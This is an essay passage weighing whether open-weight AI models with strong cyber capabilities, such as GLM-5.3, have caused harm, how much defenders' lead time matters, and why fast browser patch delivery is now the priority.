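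In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. A few weeks before that piece, Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after Z.ai released its weights.

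After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. His claim that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold "by all measures" was too strong, because the model still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

The lack of visible harm in September doesn't settle whether the lag mattered. Defenders may have used their four months well, in which case it mattered a great deal. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt the model, or have kept successful attacks quiet. The October disclosures are equally ambiguous, because disclosures would also increase if defenders were looking harder for bugs.

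The lag matters most before an open-weight model can carry out a given attack, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. That period is over for the Firefox attack. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build each exploit, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so their makers' most urgent task is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.
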